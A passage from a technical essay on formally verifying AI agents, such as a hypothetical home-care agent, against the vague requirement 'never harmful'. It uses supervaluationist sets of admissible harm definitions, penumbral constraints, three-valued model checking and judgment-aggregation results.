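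| 5 | not harmful | not harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 4 | not harmful | not harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 3 | not harmful | not harmful | not harmful | not harmful |

To describe a labelling like this, we only need to say for each severity how long an outcome must last before it is harmful. There are five options per row: a minute, an hour, a day, a week, or longer than any of these. If we chose freely in each row, we would get 5⁴ = 625 labellings. But the required duration also can't go up as severity goes up, so the boundary between harmful and not harmful must be a staircase that runs from the top left corner of the grid to the bottom right. Every such staircase has eight steps, four across and four down, and we can choose which four go across in

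C(8,4) = 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways. So monotonicity reduces 65,536 labellings to 70. The smaller set is also cheaper to check.

### When the excluded labellings change the verdict

If the only requirement is "never harmful" and people have already labelled all the clear cases, the excluded labellings make no difference. The strictest of the 16 labellings counts all four borderline severities as harmful, and the most lenient counts none of them. Both are monotone (*t* = 3 and *t* = 7). A system that passes the strictest labelling also passes the other fifteen.

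Monotonicity does affect "never harmful" when there are few labels. Suppose people have labelled only severities 2 and 7, with 2 labelled harmless, and system A can reach severities 0, 1 and 2. Without monotonicity, 0 or 1 is harmful in 384 of the 512 possible labellings. A fails under those and passes under the rest, so its verdict is indeterminate. With monotonicity, 0 and 1 must be harmless because 2 is, so A is verified.

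The constraints also matter for more complicated requirements. We may want the agent never to turn a situation that isn't harmful into one that is, which in LTL is

□(¬harmful → ○¬harmful)

where ○ means "in the next state". Suppose each of the agent's actions lowers the severity of the client's situation by one point, whatever it was before. Surely this agent should pass. It does pass under all five thresholds, but it fails under the other 11 of the 16 free labellings. If severity 4 is harmful and severity 5 isn't, for example, then easing the client's pain from 5 to 4 breaks the requirement. On the grid, an agent that can reduce either severity or duration by one step passes under the 70 monotone labellings and fails under the remaining 65,466. A checker without the constraint would refuse to verify a purely helpful agent, and every counterexample it produced would rest on a definition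 that nobody could hold.

Requiring exclusion can likewise let a system pass that would otherwise fail. Suppose an agent does exactly what its client asks, and is required to do nothing harmful if she asks only for harmless things. The agent meets this requirement under the 15 pairs of thresholds that obey exclusion. Under the other 10, some request is both harmless and harmful, so the agent fails by carrying it out.

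We must also read "harmful" the same way throughout a requirement. An ambiguous word can change its meaning within a sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that vague sentences are hard to read in this mixed way. If the checker used threshold 5 for the first "harmful" in the LTL formula and threshold 3 for the second, the helpful agent would fail again when it lowered the severity from 4 to 3.

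### Relevantly identical and nearly identical cases

Extending parity to cases that are almost the same would give the tolerance principle. As *Rough concepts (2019)* states it, if a word applies to one thing, it also applies to anything that differs very little from that thing in relevant respects. Some logicians even define vague words as those that obey this principle.

No sharp definition can obey tolerance, as long as there are clear cases on both sides. If one point of severity counts as a very small difference, applying tolerance repeatedly takes us from a harmful 7 down to a harmful 0, which is the sorites paradox. Each of the five thresholds breaks the principle at exactly one place, between *t* − 1 and *t*. Fine concludes that the principle is false on every admissible sharpening. It looks true partly because it fails at a different place from one sharpening to the next, so we can't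 identify any single step as the wrong one.

An engineer who added tolerance to the constraints would therefore get an empty admissible set. Every system passes all the definitions in an empty set, so even system C, which can break someone's hip, would count as verified. It would also count as refuted, since it passes none of them. This is why *D* must contain at least one definition.

The ordering can introduce the same mistake. Bennett allows that we might sometimes want to treat two things as equally tall if they differ only slightly. But the ordering is also transitive, so if *x* is at least as bad as *y* and *y* is at least as bad as *z*, then *x* is at least as bad as *z*. If severities one point apart always counted as equally bad, severity 0 would be as bad as severity 10.

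### Disputes about the ordering

Monotonicity is hard to deny when one outcome is at least as bad as another in every relevant respect. But often each of two outcomes is worse than the other in some respect. Bennett's example is "athletic", which depends on speed, agility, strength and stamina, among other things, and one person may be faster than another but have less stamina. Similarly, a bruise may be worse for the client's body than a camera in the bathroom, but better for her privacy. Monotonicity doesn't restrict such pairs, so definitions can differ about which of the two is a harm.

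Engineers may want to close such gaps with a score. On the grid, they could rank severity and duration each from 1 to 4, add the two ranks, and admit only definitions that set a threshold on the total. The totals run from 2 to 8, so 8 of the 70 definitions remain.

Suppose the agent's only risky action is to give a sedative, which replaces an hour of severe agitation (severity 6) with a week of mild grogginess (severity 3). As before, the agent must never turn a situation that isn't harmful into one that is. The agitation totals 4 + 2 = 6 and the grogginess totals 1 + 4 = 5. The sedative lowers the total, so the agent passes under all 8 definitions and is verified.

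That verdict is a mistake if some of the 62 discarded definitions were reasonable. Under 5 of the 70, the grogginess is harmful and the agitation isn't. One of these counts a borderline outcome as harmful only if it lasts a week, which seems sensible for someone who cares mainly about lasting effects. With all 70 definitions in the set, the agent is indeterminate.

Fine observes that ruling out sharpenings makes a language more precise. By adding the score, the engineers partly chose a definition of "harmful", much as they would have by picking a threshold, but this choice looks like a rule of logic.

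### Disputes about relevance

Parity depends on agreement about which respects are relevant. Bennett concedes that this isn't always clear, even for ordinary adjectives. If engineers leave out a relevant respect, parity requires definitions to treat cases alike even when they differ in that respect. Everyone agreed that a lukewarm supper is harmless, but they were presumably thinking of one supper. Suppose an agent serves one every night for a year. If duration is irrelevant, the year of suppers has the same severity as a single one, so it must be harmless too, and the agent is verified as never harmful. If duration is relevant, a definition can count the year as a harm and the single supper as harmless, and the verdict on the agent becomes indeterminate.

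Leaving out the baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened, can exclude a theory of harm. Suppose an agent pulls its client away from a falling shelf and sprains her wrist, and on another day bumps into her and bruises her arm. On the counterfactual account, the bruise is a harm but the sprain isn't, because without the agent the shelf would have hurt her more. If we compare only the injuries, the sprain is worse, so monotonicity makes the counterfactual account inadmissible. The account becomes admissible again if the baseline is one of the relevant respects.

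Exclusion rules can also be wrong. An injection can be both harmful and beneficial, since it can protect someone against a disease and still give her a bad reaction. A rule that nothing is both would clear the agent of any harm that comes with a benefit.

These mistakes all remove reasonable definitions. Listing an extra respect as relevant is safer, because fewer outcomes are then comparable and more definitions survive. A reasonable test for a constraint is whether people who reject it have misunderstood the word or just disagree with us. Fine's own list includes the doubtful constraint that if sociology is a science then so is psychology, which somebody could deny while understanding the word "science". Where a constraint on "harmful" is similarly doubtful, engineers can run the check both with and without it. If the system passes only with the constraint, the certificate should list the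 constraint alongside the verdict.

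## How are the three verdicts computed?

For the requirement "never harmful", engineers can compute the verdict with two queries to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. The first query looks for an admissible definition on which some reachable state is harmful:

∃*d* ∃*s* (A(*d*) ∧ R(*s*) ∧ H(*d*, *s*))

Here A(*d*) means that *d* is admissible, R(*s*) that the system can reach state *s*, and H(*d*, *s*) that *s* is harmful under *d*. The penumbral constraints are part of A. If there is no such definition, the system is verified. The second query looks for an admissible definition on which no reachable state is harmful:

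∃*d* (A(*d*) ∧ ∀*s* (R(*s*) → ¬H(*d*, *s*)))

If there is no such definition, the system is refuted. If both queries have solutions, it is indeterminate.

System B is the version of the home-care agent whose worst reachable severity is 5, and the admissible thresholds run from 3 to 7. For the first query the solver can return *t* = 3 and a state of severity 5, so B is not verified. For the second it can return *t* = 6, so B is not refuted. The verdict is therefore "indeterminate", and the engineers also have a definition that B fails, a state that makes it fail, and a definition that B passes. System A never gets past severity 2, so the first query has no solution and A is verified. System C can reach severity 8, so the second query would need a threshold of at least 9, which is not admissible, and C is refuted.

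The same method works for other requirements. The engineers look for an admissible *d* under which the system fails φ(*d*), and then for one under which it meets φ(*d*). Before either search, they should check that A has a solution, since contradictory constraints would leave the admissible set empty.

### Partial models and strong Kleene evaluation

Some other program verification methods also give three answers, but they start from gaps in a model instead of a set of definitions. In *Generalized Model Checking*, Bruns and Godefroid (2000) address systems too large to explore completely. They use a partial model, in which each basic fact about a state is true, false or unknown. A completion replaces every "unknown" with "true" or "false". For the home-care agent, we could mark "harmful" as true at severities of 7 or more, false at 2 or less, and unknown from 3 to 6.

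Strong Kleene evaluation, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, computes the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. It ranks the values in the order false, unknown, true. An "and" statement takes the lower value of its two halves, and an "or" statement takes the higher. "Not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged. "Always" works like a long "and", so it takes the lowest value at any point on a run. The system takes the lowest value of any of its runs.

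On system B, "not harmful" is true at severities 0 to 2 and unknown at severities 3 to 5. The lowest of these values is unknown, so "never harmful" is unknown. By the same reasoning, "never harmful" is true of A and false of C. Strong Kleene evaluation therefore gives the same verdicts as the two queries on all three systems.

Bruns and Godefroid also show how to get these values by running an ordinary model checker at most twice. The engineers first rewrite the requirement so that "not" applies only to basic facts, then treat "harmful" and "not harmful" as two separate labels. They make a pessimistic copy of the model, in which every unknown label is false, and an optimistic copy, in which every unknown label is true. A requirement is true if it holds in the pessimistic copy, false if it fails even in the optimistic copy, and unknown otherwise. For B, the pessimistic copy removes the label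 "not harmful" from severities 3, 4 and 5, so "never harmful" fails. The optimistic copy gives them that label, so "never harmful" holds.

Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2018), in *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design*, built a design tool on this procedure. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with four states: off, idle, moving and cleaning. The designer has not yet decided whether the robot draws dust while it is moving. The tool finds that the design satisfies the requirement that the robot must be on before it can move. The design violates the requirement that a robot which is on but stationary must be drawing dust, because the robot can sit idle forever. The requirement that the robot draws dust only at the cleaning site is "possibly satisfied", and the tool returns a run on which it might fail: the robot starts moving and never arrives.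 If the designer decides that the robot does not draw dust while moving, the tool can prove this last requirement.

"Unknown" here is different from a borderline case of harm. The vacuum cleaner's designer can remove the unknown by making a decision about the robot, but severity 5 is still borderline after the home-care agent's designer has made every decision about the agent.

### The thorough semantics

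Strong Kleene evaluation can go wrong when the same unknown fact occurs twice in a requirement. Suppose the agent must alert the client's daughter whenever something harmful happens, and must record anything else in a log. At each state where something has happened, the following must hold:

(harmful and alerted) or (not harmful and logged)

Lunch is late, with a borderline severity of 4, and the agent both alerts the daughter and logs the delay. "Harmful" is unknown and "alerted" is true, so the first half is unknown. "Not harmful" is also unknown and "logged" is true, so the second half is unknown, and so is the whole statement. But the agent has done what we asked, because the first half is true if the late lunch is harmful and the second half is true if it isn't.

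The pessimistic copy shows where the mistake comes from. It sets both "harmful" and "not harmful" to false, so both halves of the requirement fail. No definition could produce that copy, because every definition counts the late lunch as either harmful or not harmful.

Bruns and Godefroid therefore introduced a second method, the thorough semantics, which is supervaluationism with completions in place of definitions. A requirement is true if every completion satisfies it, false if none does, and unknown only if some do and others don't. The late lunch has two completions, one in which it is harmful and one in which it is not. Both satisfy the requirement, so the requirement's thorough value is true.

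By a soundness theorem, whenever strong Kleene evaluation gives "true" or "false", the thorough semantics gives the same verdict, because filling in an unknown can never overturn a definite Kleene value. For example, an "and" statement with one false half stays false whatever the other half is. The methods can therefore differ only where strong Kleene evaluation gives "unknown". They always agree on "never harmful" because it uses only one of the two labels, so the pessimistic and optimistic copies match genuine completions. According to Menghi and colleagues, the two methods also agree on most LTL formulas of practical use.

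Godefroid and Piterman (2009), in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, give an example where they disagree and the correct answer is "false". A short program sets two whole-number variables three times:

1. *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.
2. *x* becomes 2 × *f*(*x*) and *y* becomes *f*(*y*).
3. *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 again, and nothing changes after that.

We know only that the function *f* returns whole numbers. At step 2, *x* must be even because it is twice a whole number, but *y* could be odd or even. The requirement is that *y* is odd at some point, and that at every point either *x* is odd or *y* is even.

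At step 2 the truth of "*y* is odd" is unknown, so both parts of the requirement are unknown, and the whole requirement is unknown on strong Kleene evaluation. But no function *f* could satisfy it. If *y* is odd at step 2, the second part fails because *x* is even there. If *y* is even at step 2, *y* is never odd and the first part fails. The thorough value is therefore false, and the engineers can establish this without looking at the code for *f*.

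Two checks can determine the thorough value of an LTL requirement. The first is whether some completion has a run that breaks the requirement. If none does, the requirement is true. The second, which usually takes more computation, is whether some completion has only runs that satisfy the requirement. If none does, the requirement is false. These checks have the same structure as the two queries about harm, but they search over completions instead of admissible definitions.

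### Adding constraints to the solver's premises

The thorough semantics covers every completion, including those that break a penumbral constraint. The helpful agent that lowers severity by one point at a time passes under all five thresholds but fails under 11 of the 16 free labellings, so the thorough value of its requirement is unknown.

*Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, by Yorsh, Reps and colleagues, gives a procedure that can exclude such labellings. They study programs that build linked lists in a computer's memory. One partial description stands for many possible memory states, but some ways of filling it in describe impossible states. They write an *integrity formula* to rule these out, and call a structure admissible if it satisfies the formula. For lists, the formula requires, among other things, that each element links directly to at most one other, and that the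 label "reachable from *x*" applies to exactly the elements one can reach by following links from *x*.

They call their method of evaluating statements supervaluational. Let Γ be a formula that describes all the admissible structures covered by a partial description, and let φ be the statement in question. The procedure makes at most two calls to a theorem prover:

1. If the prover shows that Γ implies φ, return "true".
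2. If it shows that Γ implies ¬φ, return "false".
3. Otherwise return "unknown".

One of their descriptions covers all lists with at least two elements. It has one node for the first element and a "summary" node for the rest. We want to know whether the first element links to another. The link from the first node to the summary node has the value "unknown", because the first element links to only one of the elements that the summary node stands for. Strong Kleene evaluation therefore gives "unknown". But the remaining elements are all reachable from the first, so the first must link to one of them. Yorsh and colleagues used the theorem prover SPASS to prove this.

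For harm, each structure would consist of the system and one definition. The integrity formula would contain the clear cases and the penumbral constraints, and φ would be the statement that every run of the system meets the requirement. Adding monotonicity to the integrity formula rules out the 11 bad labellings, and the helpful agent is verified. The preliminary check on the constraints is especially important because of the order of the two calls. A contradiction implies everything, so if an engineer put contradictory constraints into Γ, the first call would return "true" and the engineer might never notice the contradiction.

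### Applying one definition everywhere

Monotonicity limits how labels for different severities can vary, but a completion can also be inconsistent about cases that are exactly alike. Suppose the client sits in a slightly cold room, which is a borderline harm of severity 4. Nothing changes, so the model has a single state that repeats forever. We require that her situation never switches between harmful and not harmful:

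□harmful ∨ □¬harmful

Any definition of harm gives the state one label, so the requirement holds. But Bruns and Godefroid allow one state of the partial model to correspond to several states in a completion, so the same cold room may be harmful on Monday and harmless on Tuesday. Some completions therefore violate the requirement, and its thorough value is unknown.

Menghi and colleagues define completions more narrowly, by keeping the same states and giving each a fixed label. This solves the single-room problem. But if the client alternates between two equally cold rooms, the model has two states, and a completion can still label one room harmful and the other not, because only a definition that obeys parity has to treat them alike.

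| Method | Late lunch, alerted and logged | One cold room | Two equally cold rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Kleene evaluation | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Thorough semantics, one state can have several labels | true | unknown | unknown |
| Thorough semantics, one label per state | true | true | unknown |
| Admissible definitions | true | true | true |

These mistakes never produce a false "verified" or "refuted", as long as the partial model marks "harmful" as unknown wherever two admissible definitions disagree. Every admissible definition then corresponds to some completion, so if all completions satisfy a requirement, all the definitions do too. The same reasoning applies to "refuted". An engineer who already has a tool for partial models could therefore run it first and run the two queries only if it returns "unknown".

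Another option is to build the choice of definition into the model. *On Refinements of Boolean and Parametric Modal Transition Systems* (Křetínský and Sickert, 2013) describes a similar problem with traffic lights. In some countries the light goes straight from red to green, and in others it shows yellow and red together first. A specification can require exactly one of these, but a traffic light could still satisfy it by going straight to green in one cycle and showing yellow in the next. A parameter, *reqYellow*, can prevent this because its value is fixed for the life of the traffic light. The same parameter governs the change from green to red, so the light must use yellow for both changes or for neither.

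The threshold *t* can take the role of *reqYellow*. Engineers add *t* to the model as a variable that can start at any value from 3 to 7 and never changes during a run. An ordinary model checker can then answer the first query with a single check, by testing whether severity stays below *t* on every run of the enlarged model.

The second query is harder because the engineers need a single value of *t* that severity stays below on every run. System C has no such value. It doesn't break its client's hip every time, so severity does stay below *t* on some of its runs, but not on all of them.

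### When different runs are harmful on different definitions

The second query can also give a surprising result. Suppose the admissible set contains only the temporal account of harm and the counterfactual account, with "do nothing" as the default action. The client's welfare starts at 5, and the system has two possible runs.

In run 1 she falls ill and the agent fetches her medicine. Her welfare drops to 4, but without the medicine it would have dropped to 2. In run 2 she is recovering from an operation, and the agent keeps her in bed longer than necessary. Her welfare rises to 6, but it would have risen to 8 if the agent had left her alone.

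| Run | Welfare before | Welfare after | Welfare if the agent does nothing | Harmful on the temporal account? | Harmful on the counterfactual account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | yes | no |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | no | yes |

The system fails "never harmful" on the temporal account because of run 1, and on the counterfactual account because of run 2. Since it fails on both accounts, it is refuted. Yet neither run is harmful on both accounts, so "some run is harmful" is supertrue even though "this run is harmful" is not supertrue of any run. Similarly, van Fraassen's "or" sentence about Pegasus is true although neither half is true.

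The system is refuted even though no single run counts as harmful under every definition. Calling it "indeterminate" would be misleading, because that implies that some reasonable definition clears the system, and here none does. Someone who wants to defend the system has to propose a third definition, for example that an action harms the client only if she is worse off on both comparisons. If that definition is admissible, it clears both runs and the system becomes indeterminate.

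A checker that evaluates each run separately would miss this result. Each run is harmful on one account and harmless on the other, so its value is unknown, and strong Kleene evaluation then gives "unknown" for the whole system. The thorough semantics also gives "unknown", because one completion labels the outcomes of both runs harmless, even though neither account of harm would produce that labelling.

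Godefroid and Piterman give a formal example with the same structure. In the first state of a model, a fact *p* is unknown. The system then moves either to a state where *p* is true or to one where *p* is false. The requirement is that *p* has the same value in the first two states. For each run, we can choose a value for the first state that satisfies the requirement, but no single value works for both runs. If *p* is true in the first state, the run where *p* becomes false breaks the requirement, and if *p* is false, the other run does.

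Standpoint LTL needs some care for the same reason. In *Computational Complexity of Standpoint LTL*, each standpoint is a set of LTL models, each describing a single run. If one standpoint pooled both accounts of harm, "never harmful" would be conceivable from it, because run 1 satisfies it on the counterfactual account, even though the system is refuted. A better encoding gives each definition its own standpoint, containing all the system's runs with the labels that definition assigns. The system is verified if "never harmful" is unequivocal from every standpoint, and refuted if it is unequivocal from none. "Harmful" also has to be among the facts that each standpoint's own model labels, because Aghamov and colleagues let an agent guess the value of any other fact, and the guess could change at every step. In the first-order standpoint logic of *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, a precisification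 fixes a whole structure, so if that structure contains the states of every run, one precisification labels them all.

Disagreements of this kind can't arise on a single severity scale. One counterexample is enough to refute system C, because the run on which it reaches severity 8 is harmful on all five thresholds. When the definitions cannot be ordered, engineers may need several counterexamples, chosen so that on each admissible definition, at least one of them is harmful. Fixing only one of these runs may not be enough to verify the system. If the engineers removed run 1, the system would pass on the temporal account but still fail on the counterfactual account because of run 2, so the verdict would be indeterminate.

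### Timeouts and unfinished runs

A solver can also fail to answer a query. Yorsh and colleagues note that their theorem prover may never finish. One can stop it after a time limit and return "unknown", but the result may then be less precise than it could be. The result can also be imprecise when the prover finishes. They asked whether every list covered by their description has a last element. The answer is yes, because a computer's memory is finite. But a proof in SPASS, the prover they used, must also hold for infinite lists, which have no last element, so SPASS could not prove the statement. It could not prove the negation either, so the procedure returned "unknown".

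An "unknown" of this sort reflects a limit of the prover, and reporting it as "indeterminate" would wrongly suggest that the system passes under some reasonable definitions of harm and fails under others. Engineers should therefore report "indeterminate" only when the solver has produced both a definition that the system fails and one that it passes. The table shows what they can conclude if one query times out, assuming that the admissible set is not empty.

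| Is there a definition that the system fails? | Is there a definition that the system passes? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | verified |
| yes | no | refuted |
| yes | yes | indeterminate |
| no | timed out | verified |
| timed out | no | refuted |
| yes | timed out | refuted or indeterminate |
| timed out | yes | verified or indeterminate |
| timed out | timed out | no conclusion |

In the last three rows, a faster solver or a simpler model might still settle the verdict. Neither would help with system B, because the solver has already answered both queries for it.

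In runtime monitoring, a verdict can also be open because the monitor checks a system while it operates and has observed only part of the run. Suppose the home-care agent has worked for a month, and the worst thing it has done is serve a lukewarm supper. It has not violated "never harmful" on any admissible definition, but it could do so tomorrow, so the monitor cannot yet confirm that the run meets the requirement. Vagueness is not the cause, since the verdict would still be open if everyone agreed on a single threshold for harm.

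The monitor can distinguish the two by tracking each definition separately. If the agent causes an outcome of severity 5, the run has permanently broken the requirement on thresholds 3, 4 and 5, while thresholds 6 and 7 are still undecided. A later outcome of severity 7 would break the requirement on those too, making the run harmful on every admissible definition. If the client's family instead switches the agent off after the severity 5 outcome, the run is complete and meets the requirement on thresholds 6 and 7. The verdict is then indeterminate, and no further observation can change it.

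## Why require every definition rather than most of them?

A home-care agent whose worst reachable outcome has severity 4 is indeterminate, even though it passes under three of the five admissible definitions.

### Other ways to combine the definitions

Courts and committees face a similar problem when they must combine several people's judgments into one. The theory of judgment aggregation studies this problem, and List and colleagues apply it to vagueness. Each definition gives every claim a truth-value, and a rule combines these values into an overall verdict. The table shows what five such rules give for the claim "this agent is never harmful", for the new agent and for system B.

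| Rule | Accepts a claim if it is true under | Worst severity 4 | System B (worst severity 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationism | every definition | no | no |
| Quota of 80% | at least 80% of definitions | no | no |
| Majority | more than half of definitions | yes | no |
| One privileged definition, *t* = 5 | that definition | yes | no |
| Subvaluationism | at least one definition | yes | yes |

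Under subvaluationism, a claim is also false if it is false under at least one definition. "System B is never harmful" is therefore both true and false, so System B's developer could correctly certify the claim and a critic could correctly deny it.

Majorities and quotas depend on how we count definitions. Suppose the engineers start to record half points of severity between 5 and 7, and so add the thresholds 5.5 and 6.5. System B, which used to pass under two of five definitions, now passes under four of seven, a majority, although its behavior hasn't changed. Adding thresholds can't make B pass under supervaluationism, because it still fails at 3, 4 and 5.

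### Certified parts without a certified whole

More seriously, majority voting can accept two claims and reject their conjunction. Suppose the home-care agent has a bathroom camera for detecting falls and a door lock that stops the client from wandering off at night. Neither ever injures her. There are three admissible definitions of harm. The first counts only injury, the second counts injury and confinement, and the third counts injury and loss of privacy.

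| | The camera is never harmful | The lock is never harmful | Neither is ever harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury only | true | true | true |
| Injury and confinement | true | false | false |
| Injury and loss of privacy | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | neither |
| Subvaluationism | both | both | both |

The truth-values follow an example from List and colleagues, which has three perspectives and two unspecified sentences. One team might build the camera and another the lock. Under majority voting, each team would get a certificate, but the agent with both parts would fail by two definitions to one.

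This cannot happen if we require every definition. If the camera is harmless under all three definitions and so is the lock, then both are harmless under all three. Engineers can therefore combine any number of verified claims about the same model. They still have to model the parts together, since a harmless camera and a harmless lock might interact badly, but they would have to do that even with one agreed definition.

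Subvaluationism doesn't allow claims to be combined either. Fetching medicine is harmless on the counterfactual account, and keeping the client in bed too long is harmless on the temporal account, so each behavior would get a certificate. But the agent that sometimes does one and sometimes the other fails on both accounts.

Raising the quota reduces the problem without removing it. If there are ten definitions and ten features, each feature could be harmful under exactly one definition, with no two features sharing the same one. Every feature would then pass under nine of the ten definitions, but an agent with all ten features would pass under none.

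List and colleagues give a formula for how high a quota must be to avoid outright contradiction. A set of claims is minimally inconsistent if the claims cannot all be true, but removing any one would make the rest consistent. "The camera is never harmful", "the lock is never harmful" and "at least one of them is sometimes harmful" form such a set. If the largest minimally inconsistent set has *k* members, any quota above (*k* − 1)/*k* avoids such contradictions. For these three claims, a quota of exactly two thirds would accept all three, as the table shows. With a quota above two thirds, any three accepted claims are all true under at least one definition, so they can't contradict each other.

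A quota can prevent contradictions and still not let us combine results. With five definitions and a quota of 80%, the camera could be harmful under one definition and the lock under another. Both would get a certificate, but "neither is ever harmful" would be true under only 60% of the definitions, so neither that claim nor its denial would meet the quota. Only a quota of 100% guarantees that a combined claim passes whenever each of its parts does.

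### The five conditions

List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets five conditions. They assume there are at least two definitions, and that the set of claims includes the negation of each claim and the conjunction of any two.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every combination of truth-values that the definitions might supply, provided each definition is consistent and settles every claim.
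- *Consequence-closed truth*: the rule accepts whatever follows logically from the claims it accepts. Majority voting breaks this condition in the case of the camera and the lock.
- *Global unanimity preservation*: if all the definitions agree about every claim, the overall verdict is the one they agree on.
- *Sentence-wise independence*: whether the rule accepts a claim depends only on which definitions make that claim true, and not on their verdicts about other claims.
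- *Sensitivity*: for each definition, there is some situation in which changing its verdicts would change the overall verdict.

The proof starts from independence. If only the definitions that make a claim true matter to its acceptance, we can describe the rule by listing the sets of definitions that are sufficient. These sets are called winning coalitions. With three definitions, for example, the winning coalitions for majority voting are the three pairs and the full set. Consequence-closure ensures that a coalition that wins for one claim wins for every claim. The winning coalitions then have three properties:

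1. The set of all definitions wins and the empty set does not. This follows from unanimity preservation.
2. If a coalition wins, so does any larger coalition that contains it. Suppose φ is true under exactly the smaller coalition and "φ or ψ" under exactly the larger one. The rule accepts φ, so it must also accept "φ or ψ", which follows from φ.
3. If two coalitions win, so does their overlap. Suppose φ is true under exactly the first coalition and ψ under exactly the second. The rule accepts both, so it must accept "φ and ψ", which is true only under the definitions that the coalitions share.

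If there are finitely many definitions, we can keep taking overlaps of winning coalitions until we reach the smallest one, *M*, which isn't empty by the first property. The rule therefore accepts exactly those claims that are true under every definition in *M*. A definition outside *M* could never affect which claims the rule accepts, so sensitivity requires *M* to contain all the definitions, and the rule is supervaluationism.

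Majority voting doesn't satisfy the third property. Two of the three definitions clear the camera and two clear the lock, but only "injury only" clears both, and one definition out of three isn't a majority.

List and colleagues characterise subvaluationism by replacing one condition, consequence-closure, with the requirement that the rule reject a claim whenever the negations of other rejected claims imply its negation. For instance, a rule that rejects φ and ψ must also reject "φ or ψ". This suits someone who thinks an "or" statement can be true only if one of its halves is. It is less useful for certification, where engineers mostly need to join claims with "and".

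### Relaxing the domain and independence

Unrestricted domain is the condition that fits harm least well, because penumbral constraints rule out some combinations of verdicts. For example, on a single severity scale, an agent that passes at threshold 3 also passes at 7. List and colleagues show that majority voting is consistent if the definitions can be ordered so that, for every claim, those that make it true all come before or all come after those that make it false.

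For claims of the form "this agent is never harmful", the five thresholds form such a line, and the majority verdict always matches the verdict at the middle threshold, *t* = 5. Majority voting on these claims therefore amounts to picking threshold 5, the practice that supervaluationist verification was meant to replace. Majority voting also fails when claims of different kinds are combined. Suppose agent X has a worst severity of 3 and agent Y a worst severity of 5. "X is never harmful" is true under four definitions and "Y is sometimes harmful" under three, but both are true under only two, thresholds 4 and 5. A majority would therefore accept each claim separately but reject the two together, which is the comparison a buyer might most want to make.

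A variant of the theorem drops the unrestricted domain condition and applies to one fixed set of verdicts. It replaces independence with neutrality, which means that two claims get the same overall verdict if exactly the same definitions make them true. Any rule that satisfies neutrality, consistency and consequence-closure must again require unanimity within some group of definitions.

Without sentence-wise independence, many more rules are possible, such as voting on some basic claims and deducing the rest. If the engineers vote on the camera and the lock separately, both pass, and it follows that the agent with both parts passes too. But that agent is harmful under two of the three definitions, which nobody voted to overrule.

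Under another rule, the engineers consider the claims in a fixed order and vote only on those that earlier results leave open. If they vote on the whole agent first, it fails. They then vote on the camera, which passes, so the lock must be harmful. If they vote on the lock second, the camera is harmful instead. A developer who set the order could therefore decide which team got the certificate.

A third rule compares each consistent set of verdicts with the definitions' own verdicts, claim by claim, and picks the set with the fewest disagreements. For the three claims in the table, clearing both parts, only the camera, or only the lock each gives four disagreements, so the rule needs a tie-breaker to determine which parts to certify.

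Strong Kleene evaluation also loses independence, because it calculates the truth value of a compound claim from the values of its parts. This is why it gave "unknown" for the late lunch that the agent both reported and logged.

### Can one eccentric definition block a certificate?

Sensitivity may seem the least attractive condition to an engineer, because an agent that passes under ninety-nine reasonable definitions of harm but fails under one eccentric definition isn't verified.

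An agent that fails one definition and passes the rest is not verified, but it is indeterminate rather than refuted. An agent is refuted only if it fails every definition, so one that fails ninety-nine and passes one is also indeterminate.

We could also drop sensitivity. The proof shows that this leaves only rules that require agreement within a chosen subset *M* of the definitions. List and colleagues call these rules oligarchic and regard them as structurally close to supervaluationism. Engineers who keep the other four conditions can leave an eccentric definition out of *M*, but they can't include it and then outvote it. They also have to leave it out for every claim, so they can't ignore confinement when they certify the lock and then count it when they certify a wheelchair.

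So the objection is about admissibility. Anyone who thinks a definition is too eccentric to block a certificate should argue that it isn't a reasonable reading of "harmful", before seeing which agents it would affect. A definition that counts a lukewarm supper as harmful, for example, fails easily because it misclassifies a clear case. But if a definition classifies the clear cases correctly, satisfies the penumbral constraints, and is sincerely held by somebody, its unpopularity alone doesn't seem a good reason to exclude it. A definition that reflects the interests of people with advanced dementia may be rare because few people have the condition.

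If the engineers also insist that every claim comes out true or false, *M* can have only one member. This is the rule with one privileged definition, and List and colleagues compare it to epistemicism, the view that one sharp boundary is correct but unknown. A single definition lets engineers combine results, but all the other reasonable definitions stop mattering.

The theorem also holds when there are infinitely many definitions, for example if the threshold can be any real number from 3 to 7. The first four conditions then permit a new rule, which accepts a claim if it is true under all but finitely many definitions. An agent whose worst severity is exactly 3 would pass, since it fails only at *t* = 3. An agent whose worst severity is 3.1 would not, because there are infinitely many thresholds from 3 to 3.1. Engineers can combine results under this rule, since two finite lists of exceptions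 make another finite list. But no single definition can affect the outcome, so sensitivity excludes the rule.

### Weighting the definitions

A compromise would be to keep the eccentric definition but give it little weight. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, weight requirements in this way for robots that learn a task from demonstrations. If a teacher sets a dinner table and always puts down the dishes before the cutlery, this could be a social convention or a coincidence. The robot therefore gives each candidate LTL formula a probability of being the true specification. Shah and colleagues propose four ways to act on these probabilities:

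- *Most likely*: satisfy the formula with the highest probability.
- *Maximum coverage*: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- *Minimum regret*: add the probability of each satisfied formula, subtract that of each violated one, and maximise the total.
- *Chance constrained*: choose an acceptable probability of failure, δ, keep the most likely formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, and apply the previous method to those.

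*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives an example with a fork, a bowl and a plate, and two candidate formulas with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The robot does best if it places the plate, then the bowl, and leaves the fork alone. This satisfies both formulas and scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 on minimum regret. If the less likely formula is the one that requires the plate, placing only the bowl scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

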